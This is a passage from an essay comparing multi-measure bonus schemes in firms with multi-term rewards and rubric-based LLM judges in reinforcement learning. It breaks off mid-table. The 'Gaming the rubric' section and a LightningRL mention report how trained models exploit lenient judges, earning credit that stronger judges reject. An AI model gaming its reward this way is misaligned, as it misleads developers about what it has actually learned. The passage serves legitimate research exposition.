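The firms didn't balance difficulty within a plan either. In plans with two targets, the harder one had a 67% chance of success on average and the easier one 79%. In plans with three, the average chances were 61% for the hardest and 84% for the easiest. Some of the wider gap is due to arithmetic, since the highest and lowest of three numbers tend to be further apart than two numbers are.

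These gaps are smaller than the one in the hotel example. If luck follows a normal curve and is equally large on every measure, an extra unit of effort raises the chance of hitting a target about 1.1 times as much when that chance is 69% as when it is 75%. For 61% and 84%, the ratio is about 1.6. A ratio of four would require chances of about 50% and 95%. So differences in difficulty probably push most of these managers only slightly further toward financial results than the weights already do. The effect could be much greater in particular companies, and the survey doesn't show how anyone divided their effort.

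The results supported the prediction about retention. In companies where respondents strongly disagreed that keeping executives was the key objective of the bonus plan, raising the financial weight from 50% to 100% was associated with a drop in the estimated chance of meeting the financial targets, from 71% to 64%. Where they strongly agreed, the chance rose from 71% to 84%. The evidence for the drop is weaker, because it was only marginally significant when Matějka and Ray analysed the companies with low retention concerns separately. The published study, with 877 respondents, reports the same pattern.

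Firms also set easy targets for less respectable reasons. Park, Kim and Matějka find in *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty* that earnings targets in chief executives' bonus plans are easier where firms worry about retention and where the chief executive is hard to remove. Lenihan and Brennan (2023) find in *Difficulty of Sustainability Performance Targets in CEO Bonus Plans* that S&P 500 companies set their sustainability targets below what they had already achieved. A target that low has little effect on effort, just as a reward term that every answer in the group earns has no effect on a GRPO update.

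### Seventeen measures with equal weights

The distributor of heating and plumbing products that put one division on a scorecard gave every measure the same weight. Economist Rachel Griffith and management researcher Andrew Neely studied the effects using the firm's monthly accounts. The figures below come from their 2008 working paper, *Incentives and Managerial Experience in Multi-Task Teams*.

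Until August 2002, both divisions paid branch staff bonuses out of branch profit, and each branch manager decided how to divide them. Senior managers thought this scheme made branches compete for the same customers, led managers to time investments to protect their bonuses, and gave staff little reason to look after customers whose loyalty would bring in profit later. The managing director of one division, who was keen on new management methods, replaced the profit bonus with a scorecard. The other division kept the old scheme, and the firm treated the change as a trial.

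The scorecard had 17 measures, including return on capital, sales growth, customer retention, stock availability, staff turnover and spending with approved suppliers. Each month the firm graded every branch green, amber or red on each measure, for 3, 1.5 or 0 points. A branch could earn at most 51 points a month per employee, and each point was worth £1 to an ordinary worker and more to a manager. An ordinary worker could therefore earn up to £612 a year, about 5% of a typical £12,000 salary. The total bonus fund was about the same as before.

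Each measure had two targets, amber and green, each worth 1.5 points. A branch just below a target had much to gain from working on that measure, while a branch far below amber or well above green had almost nothing to gain. A green on staff communication earned the same 3 points as a green on return on capital, regardless of their value to the firm, so Jensen's objection about trade-offs applied to the scheme. Griffith and Neely expected that, with equal rewards, people would spend more time on the tasks they found easiest and those where they could most readily see an improvement.

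Griffith and Neely estimated the effect by pairing each of 156 scorecard branches with the nearest branch of the other division, on average 4.5 kilometres away, and measuring how the gap in results between them changed. The two divisions sold different products, but to many of the same builders. The estimate allowed for the weather and for national demand in the kinds of construction each division served.

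Sales rose by about £4,500 a month per branch while the scorecard was running, relative to the paired branches, or about 3% of an average branch's sales. The comparison includes the year after the scheme stopped, when sales in the scorecard division seem to have stayed somewhat higher. Compared only with the years before the scheme, sales rose by £8,305 a month in its first year and £8,903 in its second.

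Most of the extra sales revenue went on costs. Besides the cost of the extra goods, transport costs were £704 a month higher in the first year and £1,014 higher in the second, and labour costs also rose. Griffith and Neely conclude that costs rose at least as much as sales and that trading profit did not improve. Their point estimates do show trading profit £771 a month higher in the first year and £995 higher in the second, but both are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The scorecard division's profits had also been falling relative to the other division's before the scheme began, and this relative decline stopped once it started. If the decline would otherwise have continued, the scheme helped profits more than the estimates suggest.

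### What the managers worked on

Griffith and Neely interviewed 20 branch managers. Most liked the scheme, but several doubted the figures, and some felt they had no control over certain measures. One gave the example of debt collection, since a manager could not make a customer with no money pay.

Another manager described looking over the month's reds, ambers and greens, knowing which ones were easy to influence, and working on those. "The ones I couldn't do, I just had to leave," the manager said. Because all the measures paid the same, the manager chose those where effort was most likely to change the colour, as the formula implies.

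The interviews also suggest that one manager may be able to improve a measure that another cannot. The customer retention report showed how many customers a branch had kept compared with before, but not who had left or why, and some managers said they could do nothing with it. One experienced manager asked the long-serving counter staff, who noticed when a regular stopped coming in, and the branch could then do something about it. An hour spent on retention is more likely to turn an amber rating green if the branch knows which customer to telephone.

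The accounts also show larger gains under experienced managers. Trading profit rose by £1,854 a month in the scheme's first year and £2,218 in its second in branches whose manager had more than ten years' experience. In branches with less experienced managers, the rises were £206 and £70, neither distinguishable from zero. The study's journal version, *Performance Pay and Managerial Experience in Multitask Teams* (Griffith and Neely, 2009), also concludes that branches with more experienced managers responded better.

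One weakness is that the staff records date from the scheme's second year. If struggling branches had already lost their managers by then, their struggles would explain some of the link with newer managers.

Branches that scored well on the nonfinancial measures also did better financially, including those whose profits had been poor before. Griffith and Neely take this as a sign that the firm had chosen sensible measures. But the comparison can't rule out that some managers became better at everything during those two years, which would produce the same result.

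Experience doesn't always make bonuses more effective. *Performance Pay and Prior Learning* describes two field experiments in a retail chain that introduced sales bonuses, first for district managers and later for store managers. The bonuses had a negligible effect on average and worked only in stores where job experience was low. The two studies' results are easier to reconcile if years of learning what sells leave a manager with little to discover when a sales bonus arrives, but also make a report with 17 lines easier to understand. Neither study tests this explanation.

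### Three changes at once

In August 2002, the distributor replaced one measure with 17, replaced the manager's discretion with a formula, and began sending each branch a detailed monthly performance report. Griffith and Neely believe that the information mattered more than the incentive. This is plausible because the bonus was modest, and moving a measure from red to green earned an ordinary worker only £3 a month. But every branch in the division got all three changes together, so we can't use the accounts to separate their effects. An experienced manager might equally have been better at earning points.

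Neely had already studied a similar scheme at a British wholesaler of electrical components (*Does the Balanced Scorecard Work*, 2008). The firm had paid branch managers on their own branch's profit, and the branches had responded by undercutting each other. The Newcastle branch would rather send light bulbs 300 miles to a regular customer working in London than pass the order to the London branch. In January 2001 the firm moved to a scorecard with the same 3, 1.5 and 0 points, but the value of a point depended on the whole company's profit.

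Sales rose 3% that year and fell 11% the next, after the firm had gone back to reporting branch profits. These figures alone don't show that the scorecard worked, because sales and gross profit grew about as fast in similar branches without one. Those branches belonged to another wholesaler, which had bought the firm in 2000 and kept the old reports in its own branches. Neely compared 56 pairs of branches from the two firms, each pair in the same town. The trial also changed more than the bonus, because the firm stopped showing branch managers their own profit and loss accounts for that year.

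## Supervisors who weight the measures by judgement

The distributor and the wholesaler fixed the value of every point in advance, so no supervisor could adjust a bonus when a measure turned out to be misleading. Discretionary weighting lets supervisors make that adjustment, but their choice of weights can change a bonus as much as the results do. The hotel manager who missed the profit minimum earned $7,500 under weights of 50% on profit, 30% on guests and 20% on staff. An owner who decided afterwards to count profit for 80% and the other two measures for 10% each would pay $3,000 for the same year. Weights of 20% on profit, 50% on guests and 30% on staff would raise the bonus to $12,000.

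### Reasons to leave the weights open

The owner may know things that no one could have written into a contract. Suppose the council closed the road to the hotel for most of the summer. Under a formula, the manager's bonus would fall with profit, but an owner who knows about the road can give profit less weight that year. If the owner noticed that the guest score jumped when the front desk began offering free drinks for top marks, the owner can discount that increase too.

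Firms seem to rely on judgement where formulas would work worst. *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation* (Dai, Kuang and Tang, 2016) reviews studies that found judgement played a larger part in chief executives' pay where financial measures were a poor guide to performance. Private firms, which have fewer objective measures, also use it more than public ones. Gibbs and colleagues studied car-dealership managers' bonuses and found that judgement reduced conflicts between the firm's goals and its employees' goals, and helped raise satisfaction and performance.

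Meyer (2002), in *Rethinking Performance Measurement*, argues that measures lose variance with use, until they no longer separate good performers from bad ones. A supervisor can stop relying on such a measure at once, whereas a formula stays in force until someone rewrites it. Meyer also points out that profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and operating efficiency are only weakly correlated across firms. Different weights can therefore rank managers in different orders, so whoever sets the weights has a large influence on who is judged to have done well.

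Meyer still doubts that discretion solves the problem. People game a formula that combines the measures, but when supervisors combine them by judgement, people can't see how their results lead to their pay.

### A bank that abandoned its scorecard

*Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (Ittner, Larcker and Meyer, 2003) follows a leading international retail bank, which it calls Global Financial Services, over several years. In the mid-1990s the bank introduced a balanced scorecard for its US branches and based bonuses on it, but left supervisors to decide how to weight the measures.

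Ittner, Larcker and Meyer compared the weights implied by supervisors' decisions with predictions from economics and psychology about which measures supervisors would count most. Economics predicts more weight on measures that are hard to manipulate or that forecast later profit. Psychology predicts more weight on measures that are easy to understand and compare, such as a result with a target beside it. The table follows a summary by the accounting professor James Martin.

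| Measures expected to get more weight | Result |
|---|---|
| Nonfinancial measures that better predict financial results | Not supported |
| Objective rather than subjective measures | Supported for financial and customer measures, not for strategy measures |
| Results rather than the activities that drive them | Supported for financial measures, not for strategy measures |
| External rather than internal measures | Supported for financial and customer measures, not for strategy measures |
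| Measures built from several indicators | Supported for financial and customer measures, not for strategy measures |
| Measures with targets | Supported |
| Financial or nonfinancial measures (no clear prediction) | Supervisors put more weight on financial measures |

These rows are not independent tests. A branch's financial results are objective, measure outcomes, and usually come with a target, so a habit of looking at them first would produce several of the "supported" entries.

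The first row is the most awkward for defenders of discretion. Scorecards include nonfinancial measures largely because they give early notice of financial results, but supervisors gave no extra weight to the measures that did this best. That doesn't prove they made a mistake, because in Banker and Datar's theory a measure deserves weight for what it reveals about the manager's effort. A measure can forecast a branch's profit for reasons unrelated to its manager, such as a new housing estate nearby. But the supervisors had little reason to think they were filtering out such effects, and they also gave weight to measures that didn't predict the results the bank wanted.

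Supervisors also ignored some measures on the scorecard, counted factors that weren't on it, and changed the criteria from one quarter to the next. Any of these could be good judgement in a particular case. For example, a supervisor might add a factor to allow for the closed road, or ignore a measure that is no longer useful. Branch managers couldn't tell good judgement from whim, and many complained of favouritism and of not knowing what the bonus depended on.

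The bank eventually replaced the scorecard, which was meant to balance financial results against other measures, with a formula that paid for revenue alone. Part of the reason may be how managers respond when the weights aren't fixed. If financial results always count and the other measures count only in some quarters, a manager who wants a bonus will work on the financial results. The firm then gets much the same effort as it would from a purely financial plan, but with complaints about favouritism. The study covers only one bank, and the complaints don't establish that supervisors had favourites.

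### What evaluators overlook

In an experiment that Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio published in 2000, business students played a senior executive of a clothing company and rated the managers of two divisions. Each division's scorecard had some measures common to both divisions and some specific to its own business. The students based their ratings on the common measures and in effect ignored the specific ones, a pattern researchers call *common-measure bias*.

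Relying on shared measures is a natural shortcut. An owner can compare the profits of a city hotel and a ski resort directly, but the hotel has no equivalent of the resort's ski school score. There is also a good reason to give shared measures more weight, because a bad year for the whole industry lowers both units' results and comparing them removes that effect. This justifies giving the ski school score less weight, but not ignoring it. Once the resort's manager learns that the score never affects the rating, the scorecard loses the effect of the measures that Kaplan and Norton wanted most, the ones that reflect a unit's own strategy.

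Researchers later looked for remedies. Libby, Salterio and Webb found in 2004 that evaluators used the specific measures more when they had to justify their ratings to a superior, or when an outside party had vouched for the quality of the measures. Banker, Chang and Pizzini found in the same year that evaluators who received a clear account of a division's strategy relied more on the measures linked to it. But accountability doesn't always help. Dai and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which holding evaluators responsible for the results of their ratings made them use irrelevant information more. This may be compatible with Libby, Salterio and Webb's finding, since explaining how one reached a rating differs from answering for its results.

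Evaluators also trust records more than another person's judgement. Dai and colleagues asked professional employees to play the human resources director of a medical wholesaler and rate the managers of two distribution centres. One manager had done better on two measures taken from company records, such as equipment maintenance, and the other on two that a vice president had scored by judgement. The participants learned that the vice president's scores had been about as accurate and reliable as the records, so the weights should be equal under Banker and Datar's formula. They still rated the manager who led on the records higher.

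In a second experiment, one manager always led on innovation and the other on the use of warehouse capacity. Participants rated the two managers similarly when the innovation score came from records, but rated the more innovative manager lower when it came from someone's judgement. They felt that relying on records made their decision more scientific, though they didn't consider judgement inappropriate or the recorded measures more important.

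This could explain some of the extra weight on financial results at the bank, but not all of it, because objective strategy measures got no extra weight there. The participants were also rating invented managers, which removes the personal loyalties that the branch managers complained about.

Studies of real ratings find signs of such loyalties. According to Dai and colleagues, Moers found in 2005 that subjective measures were associated with ratings that were more lenient and more compressed, meaning bunched close together. Bol found in 2011 that both tendencies were stronger where information about employees was hard to gather and where supervisors had closer relationships with them. In a 2016 experiment by Bol, Kramer and Maas, more accurate information reduced compression only when the evaluation results were public, so supervisors who have accurate information may still compress ratings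 to avoid an argument.

Rating compression weakens incentives even if supervisors have no favourites. If excellent work raises a rating by only half as much as it should, the manager's incentive is the same as if every weight were halved.

### Giving supervisors the figures

Supervisors may compress ratings honestly, because they don't know enough to do otherwise. *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) adds this lack of information to the multitask model. A bank branch manager has limited time to find out what each employee has sold, and each hour spent on one product gives another noisy reading of the employee's results. With only a few readings, a careful manager will attribute part of any unusual result to error and keep the rating closer to the average.

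Take employees who sell loans and savings plans, where a unit of results is worth 2 to the bank in loans and 1 in savings plans. Suppose the noise in one reading is as large as the natural variation in results. After $t$ hours of observation, the share of any extra result that reaches the rating is

$$\frac{t}{t+1}$$

The manager rates most accurately by dividing the time so that $t+1$ for each product is proportional to the product's worth. Each weight in the last two columns is that worth multiplied by the share that reaches the rating.

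| Hours per employee | Hours on loans | Hours on savings plans | Weight on loans | Weight on savings plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Exact figures available | – | – | 2.00 | 1.00 |

When the branch manager has too little time, both weights fall by the same amount, so the less valuable product loses a larger share of its weight. With four hours per employee, loans count three times as much as savings plans instead of twice as much, and with one hour, savings plans don't count at all. The manager in this model has no favourites or biases, but someone looking only at the ratings would still see bunching and a fixation on the main product. A larger branch leaves fewer hours for each employee, so it corresponds to a lower row.

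A German retail bank tested the effect of giving branch managers figures on individual employees' performance. Each branch received a bonus pool if it met a profit target, and its manager divided the pool among employees by judgement, without access to their individual sales records. In July 2003 the bank gave the managers of 23 of its more than 250 branches figures showing each employee's contribution to profit. The managers were to use these to set individual targets and share out the pool. The project team had drawn the 23 branches at random from groups with similar size, growth and profit per employee. Manthei and Sliwka analysed the results but did not run the experiment.

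Employees in those branches phoned customers and booked about 10% more appointments than they otherwise would have. Profit rose by about 2%, and by more than 5% in the largest fifth of branches, while the smallest branches gained nothing. Loans, which brought in over 90% of profit, didn't change overall. Profit rose by roughly a fifth on investment products and by two-fifths or more on savings plans. These results match the table because the gains came where managers had the least time per employee and on products they had probably watched least.

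In branches with six or fewer employees, investment products gained even more, but profit from loans fell by nearly 3%. Everyone in a small branch sells everything, so time spent on investment products left less time for loans. Larger branches could let people specialise, and their loan profit didn't fall. Better information about the neglected product therefore shifted effort from loans to investment products in small branches, while in large branches it increased total effort.

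The experiment changed the managers' information, but it also gave employees individual targets. Before, a lazy employee could hope for a share of the bonus pool that colleagues had earned. That temptation is greater in a big branch, which would also explain the pattern by size. The gain in savings plans is uncertain too, because it came mostly after October, when customers were rushing to buy before the government cut a subsidy. Manthei and Sliwka had no data on individual bonuses, so they couldn't check how any manager's implied weights changed.

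Employees also gamed the new measure before it took effect. They booked about 11% more appointments from May, when they heard about the plan, but profit didn't rise until July. Manthei and Sliwka think employees held back sales until the bank started counting them individually.

### Judge models and rubrics

AI developers face a similar choice when no verifier can check an answer, as with most medical advice. A common solution is a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. A second language model, the *judge*, decides which criteria the answer meets. Developers can then add up the weights of those criteria, as in a bonus formula, or ask the judge for one overall score, as in discretionary weighting.

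Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared a weighted sum of criteria with a single overall score from a judge. They had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, averaging 7.5 criteria per question. Each criterion had a label that set its weight in the sum: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall", a common mistake to avoid. The reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For the overall score, the judge saw the same labelled rubric and returned a whole number from 1 to 10.

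One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 units, but the doctor should start with about 150 because correcting too fast can do harm. Suppose a model writes one long answer that calculates the 780 and recommends giving all of it, and one short answer that recommends 150 and explains why.

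| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, 780 units | Short answer, 150 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dosing formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the calculation, then the safer dose | 0.7 | Half met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Notes that the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
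| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Not met | Met |

The short answer earns 2.6 out of 5.3, or 0.49. A strict judge gives the long one 0.38, but a judge that overlooks the second half of the fourth criterion gives it 0.51, and training then favours the answer with the overdose. Each weight in the list is reasonable, but in the sum, three harmless merits and a marking error outweigh the one mistake that matters, just as the guest and staff measures outweighed the hotel's missed profit. A judge giving an overall score can mark the long answer down for the dose alone.

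Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, and found that the overall score worked best of the methods they tried. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, it did up to 31% better than a judge that scored answers without a rubric. They concede that fixed weighted sums offer more control and are easier to interpret, but say they "can be brittle". Both methods improved on the untrained model.

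One reason for caution about the ranking is that GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model that served as judge in training, also graded the HealthBench answers. A model that had learned to give answers this judge scores highly would have done well on the test too. The multiple-choice science test is less exposed to that problem, and on that test the overall score beat the judge without a rubric by a smaller margin, up to 7%.

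### Gaming the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the gain from a weighted sum is real. They trained models against one judge and had three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mark the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals they calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited to the model that all three stronger judges rejected.

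With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The reward from the weak judge kept rising almost to the end of training, so a developer watching only that number would have seen no reason to stop. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

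Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many. The most common was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, as in the overdose example. They also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, and for answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the specific point.

A better judge didn't fix the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel compared the answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in a sample of the rubrics went to things an answer should contain and only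 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right. The facts a good answer mentions are easy to list, but it is nearly impossible to list every way an answer can be wrong or tedious. The result was effort substitution towards the listed criteria, much as English doctors under the pay scheme let the unpaid checks slip.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about the weights as correlational. They trained only one model per setting, and only on weighted sums. A judge that gives an overall score could in principle penalise a rambling answer even if no criterion mentions length, but Gunjal and colleagues told theirs to base the score on the rubric, so it may also miss faults the rubric leaves out.

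### Which human failings recur

Leniency and compression, the best-documented faults of human supervisors, matter much less in GRPO training when they affect all answers equally. GRPO scores each answer against the rest of its group, so adding 0.2 to every score or halving the gaps between them changes no advantage. In a firm, leniency costs money because it raises bonuses. Rounding can still harm GRPO training, since a judge that gives all of a prompt's answers 7 out of 10 leaves the model no differences to learn from.

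Leniency towards some answers and not others carries over from supervisors to AI judges, and weak judges show plenty of it. All five candidate judges that Mahmoud and colleagues compared with the panel wrongly credited more criteria than they wrongly refused. The most lenient, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37% of the medical criteria and wrongly refused 1%. The imbalance is small for the better judges, and it may only reflect that answers failed most criteria, which left more room for undeserved credit. A model can exploit a lenient judge as a persuasive employee can exploit a lenient supervisor, but the model gets thousands of attempts at the same judge.

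Personal favouritism has no direct counterpart in GRPO, because every answer in a group comes from the same model. A judge can still give higher scores to a certain style, including that of models from its own family. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that developers usually rely on a single judge and treat the choice as an implementation detail. Earlier work had found that a panel of smaller judges evaluates better than one large judge and reduces this style bias. The paper uses a group of judges to produce the training reward itself.

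Common-measure bias doesn't arise either, at least in this form, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, and those answers share one rubric. But Gunjal and colleagues' experiments illustrate what is lost when specific measures go unused. A model they trained on the same four generic criteria for every question, such as being correct and concise, did worse than the models they trained on rubrics written for each question.

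Like the bank's supervisors, a judge that gives an overall score may ignore the weights it receives. When Gunjal and colleagues removed labels such as "essential" from the rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on part of HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the labels. The difference is too small to conclude that labels do harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Developers who want particular weights to count have to compute the weighted sum themselves, and even then the judge's scores affect the result. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that some developers replace each yes or no with the judge's probability that the answer meets the criterion, hoping for finer distinctions. But confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the sum is much the same as with yes-or-no verdicts.

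One of the bank managers' complaints was that the criteria changed between quarters. A judge model won't do this if its parameters and instructions stay fixed. But the answers of the model being trained change as it learns, and they drift towards whatever the judge fails to detect. A human supervisor who spots a new trick can stop rewarding it the same day.

The confusion that helped to end the bank's plan is also less of a problem for the model than for its developers. A branch manager has to guess what will earn a bonus before deciding what to work on, and may stop trying if they can't. A model doesn't need to guess, because training updates it according to the score whether or not anyone can explain the score. Developers can see which criteria produced a weighted sum but not what produced an overall score of 7, so they will find it harder to work out why a model trained on overall scores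 has started to go wrong.

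## How AI rewards with several terms are combined and weighted

A developer who uses a weighted sum instead of a judge's overall score must choose the weights, and several recent reports publish theirs. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) describes reasoning models trained on mathematics and code. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to write proofs and then assess them. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) covers small models that call external tools, and *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) covers agents that repair software. *Jais 3* (2026) presents a family of models built for Arabic, and the table shows its reward for following instructions.

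| Source | Main term | Secondary terms |
|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Correct answer, 0.9 | Format, 0.1; same language throughout, 0.1; length penalty of up to 0.1 |
| Shao and colleagues | Proof score, 0.76 | Accurate self-assessment, 0.24 |
| *Synthesize and Reward* | Validity, 0.5; coverage, 0.5 | Tool names, 0.2; efficiency, 0.15; arguments, 0.1 |
| *Jais 3* | Share of instructions followed, 1 | Penalties of up to 0.4 for repetition, 0.3 for too short an answer, 0.2 for the wrong script and 0.1 for too long an answer |
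| *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* | Passing every test, 1 | Penalties of up to 0.5 each for long turns and tool errors, but no more than 0.25 for both together |

Many secondary terms exist to prevent a specific problem. Mistral added the language term because its early models mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one answer. Terms for tool use can push in opposite directions. *ToolSciVer* (2026) favours correct answers that use few tool calls, while *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains search agents, adds up to 15% to the score of a successful answer for using more. Style can carry a lot of weight. *OmniVChat* (2026), on spoken dialogue, gives it 0.5 and efficiency 0.1. Safety often competes with helpfulness, and *PoEM* (2026) mixes reward-model scores for the two at 50:50, 75:25 and 25:75.

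### Written and effective weights

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the term *misweighting* for a reward that contains the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance. In the paper's example, a traffic system should keep both commuting times and acceleration low, because hard acceleration raises emissions, but the reward gives acceleration too little weight. Across the paper's experiments, which also covered other kinds of faulty reward, more capable agents often scored higher on the specified reward but lower on the true one.

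With GRPO, a developer can misweight a reward without writing down a wrong number. Suppose answer $i$ scores $r_{ik}$ on term $k$. Let $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ be the average and standard deviation of that term in the group, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the weighted totals. The answer's advantage is then

$$A_i=\sum_k \frac{w_k s_k}{s}\cdot\frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{s_k}$$

The right-hand fraction is how far the answer scores above the group's average on one term, divided by that term's spread. The left-hand fraction is the term's effective weight. Since $s$ is the same for every term, the relative influence of two terms depends on $w_k s_k$, the written weight times the spread.

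For a pass/fail term that a share $p$ of the answers earn, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *Magistral* gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and language a weight of 0.1. In a group of 16 answers where eight are correct and half stick to one language, weight times spread is 0.45 for correctness and 0.05 for language, the same 9 to 1 ratio as the weights. If only one answer is correct, the products are 0.22 and 0.05, a ratio of a little over 4 to 1. If none is correct, language determines the whole update. Standard GRPO would make that update as large as any other, because it divides by the group's own small spread. Mistral divides by the spread across a whole minibatch instead, so a group that differs only in language has little influence.

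Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, trained a model for both accuracy and speed. When every answer to a prompt was wrong, the speed term dominated the reward, which often led to reward hacking. They therefore now discard any prompt for which the model produces no correct answer.

A term's influence also depends on how much its value varies between answers. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) give a weight of 1 to the share of a rubric's criteria that an answer meets, and a weight of 0.5 to a bonus for meeting all of them. If four answers meet 7, 8, 9 and 10 of ten criteria, the standard deviation is 0.11 for the shares and 0.22 for the weighted bonus, so the bonus has about twice the influence despite having half the weight. Mehta and Chen report that most of the spread within a group comes from the bonus. This suits their purpose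 because several of their benchmarks count only answers that meet every criterion.

A reward can need a separate term for a quality that affects only a small part of the output. One *Jais 3* task is to add vowel marks to Arabic text. The marks on the last letters of words show grammatical case and are hard to get right, but there are too few of them to change the overall share of correct letters much, so the reward scores them separately.

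Terms can also cancel out. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that when two terms move in opposite directions within a group, the totals are nearly equal and $s$ is close to zero. Dividing by $s$ then turns tiny differences into large advantages.

### Normalizing each term separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) proposed normalizing the reward terms separately before adding them up, whereas GRPO adds up the terms and then normalizes the total. For each term, GDPO subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by the written weights and adds them up. Finally, it normalizes the sums across the whole batch so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates bigger.

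The paper's simplest example has two answers scored on two pass/fail terms. GRPO gives the answers the same pair of equal and opposite advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. An answer that satisfies both terms therefore gets no more credit than an answer that satisfies just one of them, whereas GDPO gives it twice as much.

A group of four shows a second kind of confusion. Correctness and brevity each have a weight of 1.

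| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage, sum first | Correctness, normalized | Brevity, normalized | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right but long | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +1.73 | −1.00 | +0.73 |
| B: wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +0.42 |
| C: wrong but short | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +0.42 |
| D: wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

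The last column leaves out the normalization across the batch, which doesn't change the order. When the terms are summed first, the update favours the right answer and the two wrong ones equally. GDPO puts the right answer ahead. In *BalCapRLa*, an Apple study of image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that with three or more answers, if the other answers stay the same, an answer's GRPO advantage depends only on its total reward.

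GDPO puts answer A first because correctness is rarer than brevity in this group, not because correctness matters more. Suppose instead that two answers are right but long, one is wrong but short, and one is wrong and long. Brevity is now rarer, so GDPO gives the wrong short answer +0.73 and the right ones +0.42 each. Summing the two rewards first would have scored all three equally, as equal weights imply. GDPO keeps information that GRPO loses, but a developer who cares more about correctness still has to give it a larger weight.

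Liu and colleagues tested the method on small open models, using one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, and, in brackets, the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before training | Sum first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
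| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat the usual method on both measures for all three models, but every model was less accurate than before training. Part of that loss came from writing shorter answers, since the test allowed up to 32,000 tokens and the models usually wrote well over 4,000 before training. On easier problem sets the two methods were closer, and GDPO was sometimes slightly behind. In a separate test of tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Chen and colleagues also found GDPO about 2% more accurate on questions about images.

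*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) had already rescaled each term within its group so that length or format couldn't overwhelm the quality of the writing.

A simpler remedy is to subtract the group's average and skip the division. When Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, none of the model's outputs had the required format. But *Jais 3* skips the division too, as do Mehta and Chen, and their models improved. One likely explanation is the scale of the terms. In the tool-calling test, correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. A group whose answers differ only in format produces a full-sized update with the division but only a small one without it.

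Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a term's written weight has the effect a developer would expect. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On the AIME, the share of answers over the length limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and it clearly rose only when the weight reached 0.25. A gate that rewarded brevity only in correct answers changed the results more than the smaller weights did. They attribute the weights' small effect to the difference in difficulty between the terms, since a model can learn to write less much sooner than it can learn to solve harder problems. Similarly, the difficulty of the targets given to Matějka and Ray's managers could count for more than the targets' weights.

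### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Some compromises are out of reach for any choice of weights. Suppose training could end in one of three policies.

| Policy | Correct answers | Short answers | Score at 50:50 | Score at 67:33 | Score at 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 20% | 50 | 60 | 68 |
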